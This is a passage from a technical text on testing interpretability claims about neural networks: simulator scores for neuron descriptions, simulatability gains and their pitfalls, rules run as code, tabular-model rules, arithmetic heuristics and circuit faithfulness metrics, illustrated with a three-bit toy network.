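The description "h fires when a and b are 1" scores 1/3 because it is wrong. The correct description, "h fires when b and c are 1", also scores 1/3 if the simulator misreads "and" as "or", because it then predicts 1 on six of the eight inputs. We therefore can't tell from the score alone whether the description or the simulator is at fault. A third possibility is that the unit follows no rule short enough to state in a sentence.

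The simulator is the easiest of the three to check. An experimenter can invent a unit that fires on every four-digit number, for example, compute its activations with a few lines of code, and give the simulator the correct description. A low score must then come from errors in the simulation. Atkinson and Feucht report that simulators in the original study improved with size but remained worse than people. Newer models are far more capable, but the check takes so little work that it is still worth doing.

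To check the description, the experimenter tries other descriptions with the same simulator and test passages. OpenAI found that scores rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing the activations. It also found that people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. Scoring a description borrowed from another unit shows how much of a score comes from general features of the text. If a revised description does much better on fresh passages, the first one was at fault.

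When a sound simulator and many attempts at description still give a low score, the unit itself may be the problem. Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 for directions that were easy to describe, alternately writing a description and adjusting the direction to fit it. These directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons. The search selected directions for their scores, so 0.718 is not typical of the layer. But it shows that the same method of describing and simulating can succeed there, which suggests that many of the neurons were unsuitable units.

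Some units look complicated only because the description has the wrong form. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), which extends simulation to image models, describes each neuron by a weighted list of concepts and finds neurons with several distinct roles. Its descriptions had ablation scores more than three times as high as those of earlier descriptions. Paulo and colleagues found a feature whose activating text had no simple pattern, and its detection score was a mediocre 0.6. But activating the feature made the model produce words related to reputation. A description of this effect would be short and accurate, but a test based only on when the feature fires would always score it poorly.

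### From one unit to the network

Even if we know for certain that h fires when b and c are 1, the network could output a OR h, output a AND NOT h, or ignore h. A heuristic for the network's behaviour must therefore describe how the unit affects the output as well as how the input affects the unit. OpenAI acknowledges this limit with the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might help the model to start the next word with a capital letter or to count sentences.

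The ablation score takes the network's output into account, but only for one unit at a time and only relative to that unit's effect. If replacing a neuron's activation with its average barely changes the output, a description whose predictions remove 90% of that change can still explain almost nothing about the network. Other units may also carry the same information, so the network works almost normally without the one under study.

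Descriptions of many units don't form a heuristic by themselves either. If a behaviour depends on ten units and each description is right on 95% of inputs, independently of the others, all ten are right on only about 60% of inputs. Someone also has to state how the units combine. For the three-bit network, adding the clause "and the output is 1 when a and h are both 1" turns the description of h into Rule D with its alignment. The swaps in the section on interchange interventions can then test the complete claim, and a simulator can use the claim to predict the network's answers instead of its activations.

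## Scoring a text description by the outputs it predicts

A sentence such as "the network answers 1 only when all three inputs are on" describes the network's outputs, so the natural test is whether it helps someone predict them. An experimenter asks a simulator to predict the network's answers with and without the sentence, and scores the sentence by how much it improves the predictions. Researchers call this usefulness for prediction simulatability.

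1. Choose test inputs that played no part in writing the description, and record the network's output on each.
2. Tell the simulator what the inputs look like and which answers are possible, and ask it to predict the network's output on each input.
3. Repeat step 2 with the description added and everything else unchanged.
4. Score both sets of predictions against the network's outputs, including its mistakes.

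gain = accuracy with the description − accuracy without it

normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without the description)

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the second formula and credits the first to Hase and colleagues (2020). The normalised gain has the same form as kappa, with the simulator's unaided accuracy in place of the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 if the simulator predicts every output correctly with the description, 0 if the description leaves accuracy unchanged, and negative if it lowers accuracy. The normalised gain becomes unstable when the simulator's unaided accuracy is already high, since a rise from 98% to 99% counts as a gain of 50%.

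### A gain of zero for an informative rule

Suppose a simulator is given only the information that the three-bit network usually outputs 0. It predicts 0 every time and is right on 7 of the 8 inputs. The table shows the results when it instead applies each written rule literally. In the last column, half of the test items are 1 1 1 and the rest are spread evenly over the other seven inputs.

| Description | Correct, all eight inputs | Gain | Normalised gain | Gain when half the outputs are 1 |
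|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 8 | – | – | – |
| Rule A (always 0) | 7 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule B (a AND c) | 7 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Rule C or D | 8 of 8 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.50 |

Rule B's text corrects the simulator's mistake on 1 1 1 and causes a new one on 1 0 1, so its gain is zero, like Rule A's. But Rule B is informative, and its kappa was 0.6 in the section on held-out inputs. Balancing the network's outputs in the test set reveals the difference between the two rules.

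No choice of inputs can distinguish Rule C from Rule D, because both texts lead to the same eight predictions. Distinguishing them would require questions about interventions, such as setting h to 1 on the input 1 1 0, but the published studies of simulatability include only questions about ordinary inputs.

### Rules and explanations of single decisions

Most of the evidence on simulatability concerns explanations of single answers rather than a rule for a whole network. A language model answers a question and explains its answer, and the simulator then predicts the model's answers to altered versions of the question, known as counterfactuals.

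The same content can score differently on the two tests. Suppose the three-bit network outputs 1 on 1 1 1, and the explanation is "because a and c are on". The counterfactuals are the three inputs that differ in one bit, and the network outputs 0 on all of them. A simulator without the explanation might repeat the original answer and get all three wrong, whereas a simulator with it gets only 1 0 1 wrong. The explanation has the same content as Rule B, which had no gain as a general rule when all eight inputs counted equally.

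A true explanation can also lower the score. The network outputs 0 for the input 0 0 0, and the explanation "because a is off" is correct, since a = 0 is enough to produce that output. A simulator that repeats the original answer is right on all three neighbouring inputs. A simulator that uses the explanation may treat a = 0 as the only reason for the output, predict that switching a on changes it, and so be wrong about 1 0 0.

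The formulas and the problems with simulators described below also apply to extracted heuristics, but the sizes of the published gains do not. An extracted rule covers a whole domain, so its test inputs should too, and the simulator has no original answer to repeat. These studies also average over thousands of explanations, each tested on a few inputs, so the averages measure how often explanations of a certain kind help, not whether a particular rule is right.

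*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) comes closer to testing general rules. It asks language models to state their policies on harmful requests, uses each policy to predict whether the model will refuse or comply, and compares the predictions with the model's behaviour. An absolute rule always predicts refusal, even on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A conditional rule predicts compliance on a harmless request if the request explicitly meets the stated condition; otherwise, the study marks the item as unpredictable. The score is the fraction of predictable items predicted correctly. A vague rule can therefore score well while making predictions for only a few items, so the share of items it covers should be reported with the score.

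### Evidence that explanations help

Mayne and colleagues evaluated explanations by 18 language models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models made yes-or-no judgements about cases from seven data sets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. The counterfactuals were other cases from the same data set that differed in at most two features. Using real cases avoids the medically inconsistent patients that artificial edits can produce, and letting two features differ tests whether an explanation captures how they combine.

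For each of 7,000 pairs of cases, five smaller language models predicted a model's answer to the second case, given its answer to the first, with or without its explanation of that answer. Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best models' explanations produced a net reduction of about a third in the predictors' errors.

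Results varied widely around these averages. The normalised gain was 42.8% on diabetes cases but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas, and some combinations of model and data set showed either no detectable gain or a loss. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved, so a single well-chosen input was enough to refute the principle as a general rule.

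Some errors were unavoidable because language models can answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to each question would reach a normalised gain of only 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%. The ceiling for an extracted heuristic is 100% if the network always gives the same output for the same input. Otherwise, the experimenter should estimate the ceiling in the same way.

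Mayne and colleagues tested whether the explanations contained anything specific to the model by replacing them with explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. They take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But most of the gain did not depend on such knowledge. Even in the GPT-5 family, where the difference was largest (35.9% against 31.7%), explanations from other families achieved 88% of the gain.

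### Evidence that they do not

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested explanations of odd behaviour in ordinary use. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B read code containing a function called randomNum(max, min), and in 26 of 30 attempts it misstated the range of values the function returns. When the parameters were renamed a and b, the error occurred in only one of 30 attempts, which suggests that the original names had misled the model.

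An automated investigator found thousands of such behaviours and tried 5 to 15 edits to the prompt for each. For each test question, a simulator read the conversation and judged whether one of these edits would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed it by 15 or less.

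Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether explanations from the models they studied, Qwen3-8B and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B, helped simulators predict those models' behaviour. They gave each model's explanation of its own behaviour to five simulators, from Gemma-3-12B to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The explanations did not improve the predictions for either model. They then trained both models on tens of thousands of explanations written by the investigator. The trained models' explanations helped the weaker simulators but made the stronger ones less accurate. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the trained models made confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, and these claims were often wrong.

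A wrong but detailed description can therefore have a positive gain if the simulator is weak enough. A weak simulator predicts poorly without a description, so a wrong description can't make its predictions much worse, whereas a strong simulator may replace a correct prediction with a wrong one. Anyone who tests an extracted rule with only one weak simulator may accept a rule that would mislead a more capable reader.

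The contrast with Mayne and colleagues probably comes more from the questions than from the simulators, since untrained explanations failed to help even the weakest of the five simulators. Karvonen and colleagues suggest the same. A judgement about a patient with nine listed features has few possible reasons, and an explanation can name the ones that mattered. The behaviours in the other study came from long, open-ended conversations, and the investigator had picked them because they were unexpected. It had considered even the edits that made no difference promising. Extracted rules usually describe networks with a fixed set of inputs and answers, which is closer to the patient example, but a rule for a chatbot's behaviour may help less than one for a classifier.

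Karvonen and colleagues also gave simulators three tools that describe a model's activations. One provided sparse autoencoder features with text descriptions, like the unit descriptions in the previous section. None of the tools improved predictions of the model's behaviour. Their outputs usually mentioned both the thing edited and the behaviour, but almost never contained a statement that one caused the other. One tool's outputs contained an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

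Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run the model could try the edit. Likewise, anyone who can run the network can get its outputs without an extracted rule. The test is meant to show how far to trust the description in cases nobody can check.

### People as simulators

A text description is meant for people, and language models may be a poor guide to what helps them. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared people and language models on yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Their 28 human participants predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, with and without its explanation of the original answer.

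With explanations, people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, roughly 15 more correct predictions in 700. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. On follow-up questions written by language models, explanations made almost no difference. On questions that Hong and Roth produced by controlled edits, such as replacing "all" with "some", average accuracy rose from 67.5% to 71.5%. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations consistently help, but a two-point gain from 28 people is too small to establish that. The rise in confidence is clearer and more worrying, because people became much surer of predictions that were hardly more accurate.

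The gains for language models were far larger, about 30 percentage points for a weaker simulator and 15 for a stronger one. Some of this may have come from the simulators answering more often, since they could apparently leave questions unanswered. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the weaker simulator's unaided accuracy was only 40.5%, below what guessing would give. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. A gain measured with a language model therefore can't replace a test with people if people are going to use the rule.

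The participants' written comments suggest what makes a description useful. They did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question, but struggled when the question changed a condition the explanation did not mention. Some abandoned a correct guess because of a plausible but irrelevant detail. A rule that states its conditions should avoid some of these difficulties.

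### What the simulator learns from a description

A description can raise the simulator's accuracy by helping it with the task, even if it reveals nothing about the network. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, asked three small language models questions about short passages. A fourth model, GPT-5-mini, predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The table shows how much each kind of explanation increased the percentage of exactly correct predictions.

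| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| The most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| A justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten fluently | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| The most influential word, in a fixed template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

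The fluent rewriting did much worse than the plain template that quoted a whole sentence, so readability does not indicate that a description is useful. The step-by-step reasoning did best, but much of its advantage came from information about the passage. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points in predicting Llama's own answers and by 18.2 points on average in predicting other models' answers. In one published example, the new question is when an "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded, and the reasoning includes the observation that the passage does not mention such an office. With that information, a simulator needs to know almost nothing about the model to predict that it will decline to answer.

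The opposite problem arises when the simulator is already so good at the task that it doesn't use the description. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, using networks that classify texts, for example by a person's occupation or the emotion expressed. They chose the test texts so that the network was wrong on half of them, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5.

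On several data sets, a prompt with only the task and the class names, and no explanation or examples of the network's answers, scored above 0.7. To reach 0.7, the simulator must have matched at least 40% of the network's errors, presumably because the same texts were hard for both. Explanations added little to the score. In one comparison of dentists, physicians and surgeons, two methods both scored 0.712, although one described the dentist class with words like "teeth" and "Dentistry" and the other with words like "Professor" and "Faculty".

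On film reviews, the simulators gave the correct label almost every time, whatever the prompt contained. The network was wrong on half of those reviews, so the simulators can have matched it on only about half. Telling the simulator to imitate the network generally lowered its score. These simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models may follow descriptions better. The explanations clearly affected the strong simulators in Karvonen and colleagues' study, since the trained explanations made their predictions worse.

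One remedy is to hide the class names, so that the simulator has to predict "Class_0" instead of "surgeon", but this rewards a different shortcut. Poché and colleagues wrote fake explanations that revealed only which class each code stood for, and these scored higher than every real method.

The three-bit network shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the right answer is a AND c, the simulator knows this, and the experimenter replaces the outputs 0 and 1 with "blue" and "red". With no other information, the simulator can only guess which colour means 1, so its expected accuracy is 50%. Telling it "red means 1" raises its accuracy to 7/8, a gain of 3/8, without describing how the network decides. A perfect description, rule D stated in colours, gains 1/2, so the leak alone achieves three quarters of that gain.

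Leakage is a particular risk when the simulator receives an explanation of the decision it has to predict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares a simulator trained with explanations to one trained without them. The first simulator also receives explanations for the test inputs, and an explanation of why a review is negative can reveal the answer. A general rule written before the test avoids this problem because it contains nothing about any particular test input.

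### Baselines and test inputs

The easiest protection is to report several baselines alongside the description's score. The score without a description measures how well the simulator predicts unaided. If the experimenter hides the class names, a description that reveals only those names shows how much leakage raises the score. A description of a different network trained on the same task serves the same purpose as the control tree in the section on held-out inputs. If it raises the score nearly as much as the real description does, most of the gain comes from information about the task.

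Poché and colleagues recommend testing on more of the network's errors, because those are the inputs on which solving the task differs from simulating the network. They also recommend unfamiliar or difficult tasks. In their experiments, explanations helped most on emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, apply a related filter, keeping only counterfactuals on which the simulator's own answer differs from the model's.

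Such filters have a drawback when there are only two possible answers. Suppose the right answer is again a AND c, and half of the test items are 1 0 1, the only input the network gets wrong, with the rest spread evenly over the other seven inputs.

| Description | Accuracy, all inputs equally likely | Accuracy, half the items are 1 0 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (simulator solves the task) | 0.875 | 0.50 |
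| Rule A (always 0) | 0.875 | 0.93 |
| Rule B (a AND c) | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| Rule C or D | 1 | 1 |

The gain for Rule D rises from 1/8 to 1/2, which makes it easier to detect in a noisy experiment. But Rule A now has a gain of 0.43, because always answering 0 happens to be correct on the network's error. If the items are split equally between 1 1 1, 1 0 1 and the other six inputs, Rules A and B both score 2/3, the same as the simulator without a description. Only the correct function then has a positive gain. A report should therefore give accuracy on the network's errors separately from accuracy on its correct answers, whatever the mixture of items.

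An average gain can also hide cases where an explanation makes predictions worse. Hase and Potts call an explanation actively helpful if the simulator is wrong without it and right with it, and actively harmful in the reverse case. A rule that corrects 20% of predictions and spoils 15% has the same gain as one that corrects 5% and spoils none, but the first is far more dangerous to rely on. In the earlier example, where the simulator guesses 0, Rule B is actively helpful on one input in eight and actively harmful on another.

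The score also depends on the type of test input. Hase and Potts trained models to give reasoning from which a simulator could predict their answers. The simulator's score rose by 35 points on counterfactuals that removed a planted cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, but by only 2 on more general counterfactuals. The first score averages success at detecting a cue's influence with success at avoiding false alarms, and the second uses a different formula, but the gap is large enough to suggest that tests with planted cues make a description look more faithful than it is.

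Poché and colleagues also advise using several simulators and reporting each one's results separately. Explanations helped three of their four simulators slightly, but the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did not follow this pattern. The set should include a strong simulator, because weak and strong ones responded differently in Karvonen and colleagues' study.

### Running the rule as code

If a rule is precise enough to write as a program, the experimenter can run it instead of using a simulator. The result is the plain agreement score from the section on held-out inputs. The program can't draw on prior knowledge of the task, and it gives the same answer every time. It also takes so little compute that exhaustive testing is often possible.

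A simulator can make a rule look better or worse than it is. Suppose the description is "the network answers 1 whenever a is on". Run as code, this rule agrees with the three-bit network on only 5 of 8 inputs. A simulator that ignores the description and computes the right answer, a AND c, agrees on 7. Rule D, run as code, agrees on all 8, but the same simulator still scores 7 when given Rule D. It would also score 7 with no description, so the gain from either description is zero.

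The literature seems to lack direct comparisons of the two methods on real networks, but they would be easy to run. The experimenter needs an answer from the network, the code and the simulator for each input.

| Code agrees with the network | Simulator agrees with the network | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Often | Often | The rule fits, and the simulator can apply it |
| Often | Rarely | The simulator misreads the rule or overrides it |
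| Rarely | Often | The simulator is solving the task itself, or the code misstates the text |
| Rarely | Rarely | The rule is wrong |

Comparing the simulator's outputs with the code's shows directly whether the simulator is applying the rule. The most informative inputs are those where the rule gives the wrong answer to the task, because a simulator that solves the task instead of applying the rule will disagree with the code there.

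Translating the description into code can introduce its own mistakes. "The network answers 1 when most inputs are on" could mean at least two of three inputs, or more than two thirds of them, and a programmer has to choose. If two people write the program independently, comparing the programs' outputs shows how ambiguous the text is. If the programs disagree on 10% of inputs, their average agreement with the network can be at most 95%, so at least some of the shortfall comes from the wording.

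Many rules contain terms that no short program can compute, such as "the request is for an educational purpose". A judge model can decide whether the term applies to each input, without seeing the rule or the network's answer, and code can then combine the judgements. The judge can still make mistakes, but it has less opportunity to replace the rule with its own solution to the task. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* divides the work in a similar way, although its judge sees the text of the rule.

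Unlike a sentence, code can also replace part of a network. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) searches for programs that reproduce the attention patterns of individual heads in language models such as GPT-2 small, and reports that programs could replace a substantial fraction of the heads without greatly changing the models' behaviour. Replacing a component tests a claim about that component, so it could distinguish Rule C from Rule D. Replacing h with a program that computes b AND c changes none of the three-bit network's outputs, while a program that computes a AND b changes the output on 1 1 0 from 0 to 1. The second program also differs from h on 0 1 1, but the output stays 0 because a is 0, so only a direct comparison with h exposes that error.

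Running the rule as code does not show whether a person can use it. A list of 500 conditions may agree with the network on every input and still be useless to a doctor who has to anticipate the network's answer during a consultation. In that case the simulator should be a doctor, and comparing the doctor's predictions with the code's output shows how much of the rule's fidelity is lost when a person applies it.

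## Applying several tests to one heuristic and reading disagreements

The table below gives the main scores of the four rules for the three-bit network. A dash means that the test does not apply to the rule. Rule A has scores for swaps because it predicts 0 after every swap.

| Test | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Rule D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, all eight inputs | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
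| Kappa, all eight inputs | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Agreement on 1 0 1, 0 1 1 and 1 1 1 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| IIA, all 64 swaps | 56 of 64 | – | 52 of 64 | 64 of 64 |
| Kappa after swaps | 0 | – | 1/7 | 1 |
| Loss recovered | 0 | 3/7 | 1/7 | 1 |
| Correlation of the text about h | – | – | 0.33 | 1 |
| Normalised gain of the text about the output | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Rules C and D score the same in every row that compares ordinary outputs, but differently in every row that involves h. Of these output scores, only kappa separates Rule A from Rule B. The kappa on ordinary inputs and the kappa after swaps are together enough to identify Rule D.

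Rule C has a higher kappa than Rule B, but Rule B recovers more of the loss. Both scores are correct; they differ because scrubbing also penalises Rule C's false claim about h. Rule C is therefore the better choice for predicting outputs, as long as its account of h is ignored. Neither rule is suitable for planning edits to h.

### Four criteria and three tabular models

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* judges rules by four criteria: correlation of at least 0.85, accuracy within 3 points of the model's, kappa of at least 0.8, and survival of an intervention.

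The models in the study receive a table of labelled rows and predict the label of a new row without further training. For two of them, TabPFNv2 and Mitra, the rule is a weighted vote. Each labelled row votes for its own label, with a weight equal to the attention it receives from the new row at layer 9, averaged over the attention heads. If three rows labelled yes, no and no receive weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the vote gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. The rule for the third model, TabICLv2, averages the final-layer activations of all rows that share a label, then picks the label whose average, or prototype, is nearest to the new row's activations.

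| Model | Rule | Model's accuracy | Rule's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | Attention-weighted vote | 85.4% | 80.4% |
| TabICLv2 | Nearest prototype | 86.4% | 85.4% |
| Mitra | Attention-weighted vote | 86.0% | 81.5% |

According to the study, the vote passes for TabPFNv2 on 40 of 49 datasets and the prototypes pass for TabICLv2 on 43. Mitra's vote correlates well (0.89) but misses the accuracy limit, with a gap of 4.5 points. TabPFNv2's vote has a larger average gap of 5.0 points, but it gets a different verdict because the study judged Mitra by its average over all datasets, and TabPFNv2 by the number of datasets it passed on and its results on tasks with few classes. The counts of 40 and 43 cover only correlation and accuracy, although the main text presents them as covering all four criteria.

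The counts and the averages each leave out part of how well the vote matches TabPFNv2. On 36 of the 40 datasets that pass, the gap is at most 1 point. If the counts and averages come from the same runs, the gap on the other nine datasets must average at least about 22 points. The vote therefore describes TabPFNv2 very well on most datasets and badly on a few. Some of the weak results come from tasks with many classes, since the average correlation falls from 0.93 with two classes to 0.80 with ten.

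The agreement figures need controls too. The vote agrees with TabPFNv2 on 87.4% of test rows. The same vote, still read from TabPFNv2, agrees with TabICLv2 on 86.2%, and the two models agree with each other on 93.4%. A rule that takes the majority label among the five most similar rows in the raw data, using nothing from inside the network, agrees with TabPFNv2 on 81.3%. Very little of the 87.4% is therefore specific to TabPFNv2. On a yes-or-no dataset where the rule and the model favour the same answer, a kappa of 0.8 requires at least 90% agreement, so 87.4% is also too low to reach it.

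The rules passed the correlation test, but their probabilities were still not usable. Calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.042 for TabICLv2 and 0.463 for its prototype rule, although the two had nearly the same accuracy. This rule can be used to predict which label the model will choose, but not how confident the model will be. The error rose less for TabPFNv2, from 0.043 for the model to 0.201 for its rule.

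### What the interventions on the tabular models tested

To test the vote, the experimenters replaced TabPFNv2's layer-9 attention with equal weights on every labelled row. Accuracy fell from 87.4% to 48.8%, about what always giving the most common label would score. The model therefore needs this attention pattern, but the fourth criterion requires the reverse experiment, which keeps the named part intact and disables the rest. Disabling a part shows that it matters without showing what it computes. In the three-bit network, for example, Rule C and Rule D both predict that fixing h at 0 would ruin the answer on 1 1 1, so that result would not distinguish them. The study reports that the equal-weights test establishes only necessity and that disabling other parts of the network lowers accuracy about as much.

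A second experiment applied each rule to the other model's activations. Prototypes formed from TabPFNv2's final layer reached an accuracy of 52.3%, and a vote read from TabICLv2's attention reached 47.0%. This is better evidence that the rules capture a real difference between the models, because a simple rule that recovers the answer from one model's activations fails on the other's, even though the two models give nearly the same answers.

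The experimenters also used the rules to predict how the models would fail. If TabPFNv2 takes a vote, flipping the labels of the most central rows should lower its accuracy. If TabICLv2 measures distances to prototypes, replacing each value with its rank within its column should lower its accuracy, because ranks preserve order but not distance. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on 24 datasets.

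| Change to the data | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | Mitra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the labels of the 15% most central rows | −3.7 | −3.3 | −2.8 |
| Replace values by ranks | −8.0 | −10.1 | −0.4 |

Both attacks worked, and they damaged TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 more than they damaged an ordinary small network trained on the same corrupted data. But they did not distinguish between the two rules, because each attack damaged both models about equally. The rank attack did not work on Mitra, even though Mitra's rule is also a vote. The study attributes this to how Mitra preprocesses its inputs.

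The rank attack is also less specific than it seems. On 16 datasets with mixed column types, TabPFNv2 lost 17 points and TabICLv2 lost 21. Two decision-tree methods, which have no attention or prototypes, lost about 14 and 11 points in a similar test. Before running such an attack, an experimenter should write down which model they expect it to hurt more, and include a model to which neither rule applies.

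The study presents the rules as simple descriptions that reproduce each model's behaviour, "not claims about internal computation". This limits what the first three criteria need to show, but it also makes the interventions harder to interpret, because a description of behaviour alone does not predict what happens when someone overwrites layer 9. The evidence fits a claim of intermediate strength, that the rule predicts most of the model's answers and that the information the rule uses is available, and needed, at the stated place.

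### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Each tabular network is represented by one rule, whereas *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) proposes hundreds of small rules for one skill. The paper studies how language models, mainly Llama3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in a single step. It concludes that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than following a general procedure or recalling each answer from memory. Many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result between 150 and 180, and slightly raise the scores of the answers that fit it.

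They first found the circuit for arithmetic. With all other components fixed at their average activations, the circuit kept 96% of the correct answer's score, measured relative to the highest-scoring answer. For each of the four operations, they then kept the 200 most influential neurons in each of 16 layers, about 1.5% of each layer's neurons. These 3,200 neurons were enough to preserve most of the score.

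Next they matched neurons to heuristics:

1. They plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the prompt and drew up types of heuristic from the patterns they recognised, such as an even first number or a result within some range.
2. For each neuron, they listed the prompts on which it was most active, taking into account how strongly it supported the correct answer.
3. For each heuristic, they listed the prompts that satisfy its condition.
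4. They assigned the neuron to the heuristic if the overlap between the two lists exceeded 0.6.

This procedure assigned at least one heuristic to 91% of the 3,200 neurons. The threshold tolerates a sizeable mismatch, and a neuron has many chances to pass because it can match any heuristic on the list. The 91% therefore measures how many neurons roughly match some heuristic on the list, not how well the list predicts the model's behaviour.

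Two knockout experiments tested whether the labels matter. In the first, Nikankin and colleagues set all neurons of one heuristic to zero and compared accuracy on 100 prompts that satisfy the heuristic with accuracy on 100 that do not. Accuracy on the prompts that satisfy it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and usually fell less on the others. They explain that it did not fall further because some neurons do not fire on every prompt their heuristic covers, and because each prompt satisfies several heuristics, so the remaining ones can still support the right answer.

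The second experiment addressed this overlap by disabling, for each prompt, neurons from several heuristics that apply to it. This reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons from heuristics that do not apply. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 neurons per layer from applicable heuristics brought accuracy close to zero at every training checkpoint examined.

The comparison with inapplicable heuristics is the strongest evidence in the study, because the labels alone determined which neurons to remove. The circuit's 96% score is not evidence that the labels are right, since the circuit would score the same without them.

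None of these results shows that the heuristics together produce the model's answers. A direct test would write the labelled heuristics as a program that adds up their contributions, then measure how often the program gives the same answer as the model, including when the model is wrong. The available evidence on errors is weak. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more applicable heuristic neurons on average, though the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly lower. The lower support is consistent with their account, but it isn't enough to predict which wrong answer the model gives.

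Other researchers describe the same skill differently. Zhou and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on arithmetic represent numbers with periodic features, which Nikankin and colleagues regard as one part of a larger mechanism. More recent work, such as *Arithmetic in the Wild*, has studied related questions with other tests. The bag of heuristics still needs a test on held-out questions, like the one Sasaki and colleagues ran for quantity comparisons.

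### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Nikankin and colleagues fixed components at their averages in one experiment and at zero in another. The choice of replacement value can decide which explanation does better in a test. Suppose one person proposes that only h matters in the three-bit network, and another proposes that only a matters. An experimenter tests each proposal by keeping the named part and replacing the other.

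| Replacement for the other part | Agreement if only h stays | Agreement if only a stays |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Its average over all inputs | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Its value on a random input | 7 of 8 | 6.5 of 8 |

Replacing the removed part's values with zero or their average makes the network output 0 on every input, whichever part stays, so the two proposals tie. When the replacement values come from random inputs, which is known as resampling, the proposal that keeps h does better.

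Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often such choices lead to the wrong preference in real models. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits for the same task. The usual faithfulness score is the KL divergence between the circuit's output, with everything outside the circuit replaced, and the full model's output. They checked this score against how often the circuit gives the full model's answer on 100 new prompts. (For one task, in which the model completes a year later than a given one, they counted valid answers instead.) A pair is misranked when the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on the new prompts.

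The pairs in the next table came from four search methods, run on four tasks in pretrained language models. ACDC removes connections that seem unimportant, EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. Each cell gives the share of pairs misranked, then the average loss of behavioural performance in those pairs, in percentage points.

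| Search method | Resampling | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% / 1.8 | 23.1% / 2.6 | 44.1% / 4.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% / 1.1 | 46.2% / 1.5 | 37.6% / 1.4 |
| ACDC | 20.6% / 0.9 | 25.2% / 1.3 | 39.9% / 1.4 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% / 2.0 | 18.8% / 4.3 | 42.9% / 11.8 |

With zero replacement, choosing by faithfulness is not much better than tossing a coin. Resampling did best for all four methods, but the behavioural standard itself uses resampling. A circuit cannot run without something in place of the missing parts, so its behaviour always depends on the replacement used. If Geng and colleagues had used zeros for the standard, the zero column might look better. The higher rates in the other two columns therefore show that those replacements give different results from resampling, not necessarily that they are wrong.

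The resampling column does not have this problem, since both scores use the same kind of replacement. But its average losses are only 0.9 to 2.0 points, and one point on 100 prompts is one prompt. A new set of prompts would probably reverse the ranking in many of these pairs. Some misranking must also occur because KL divergence and answer matching measure different things, as the section on held-out inputs showed.

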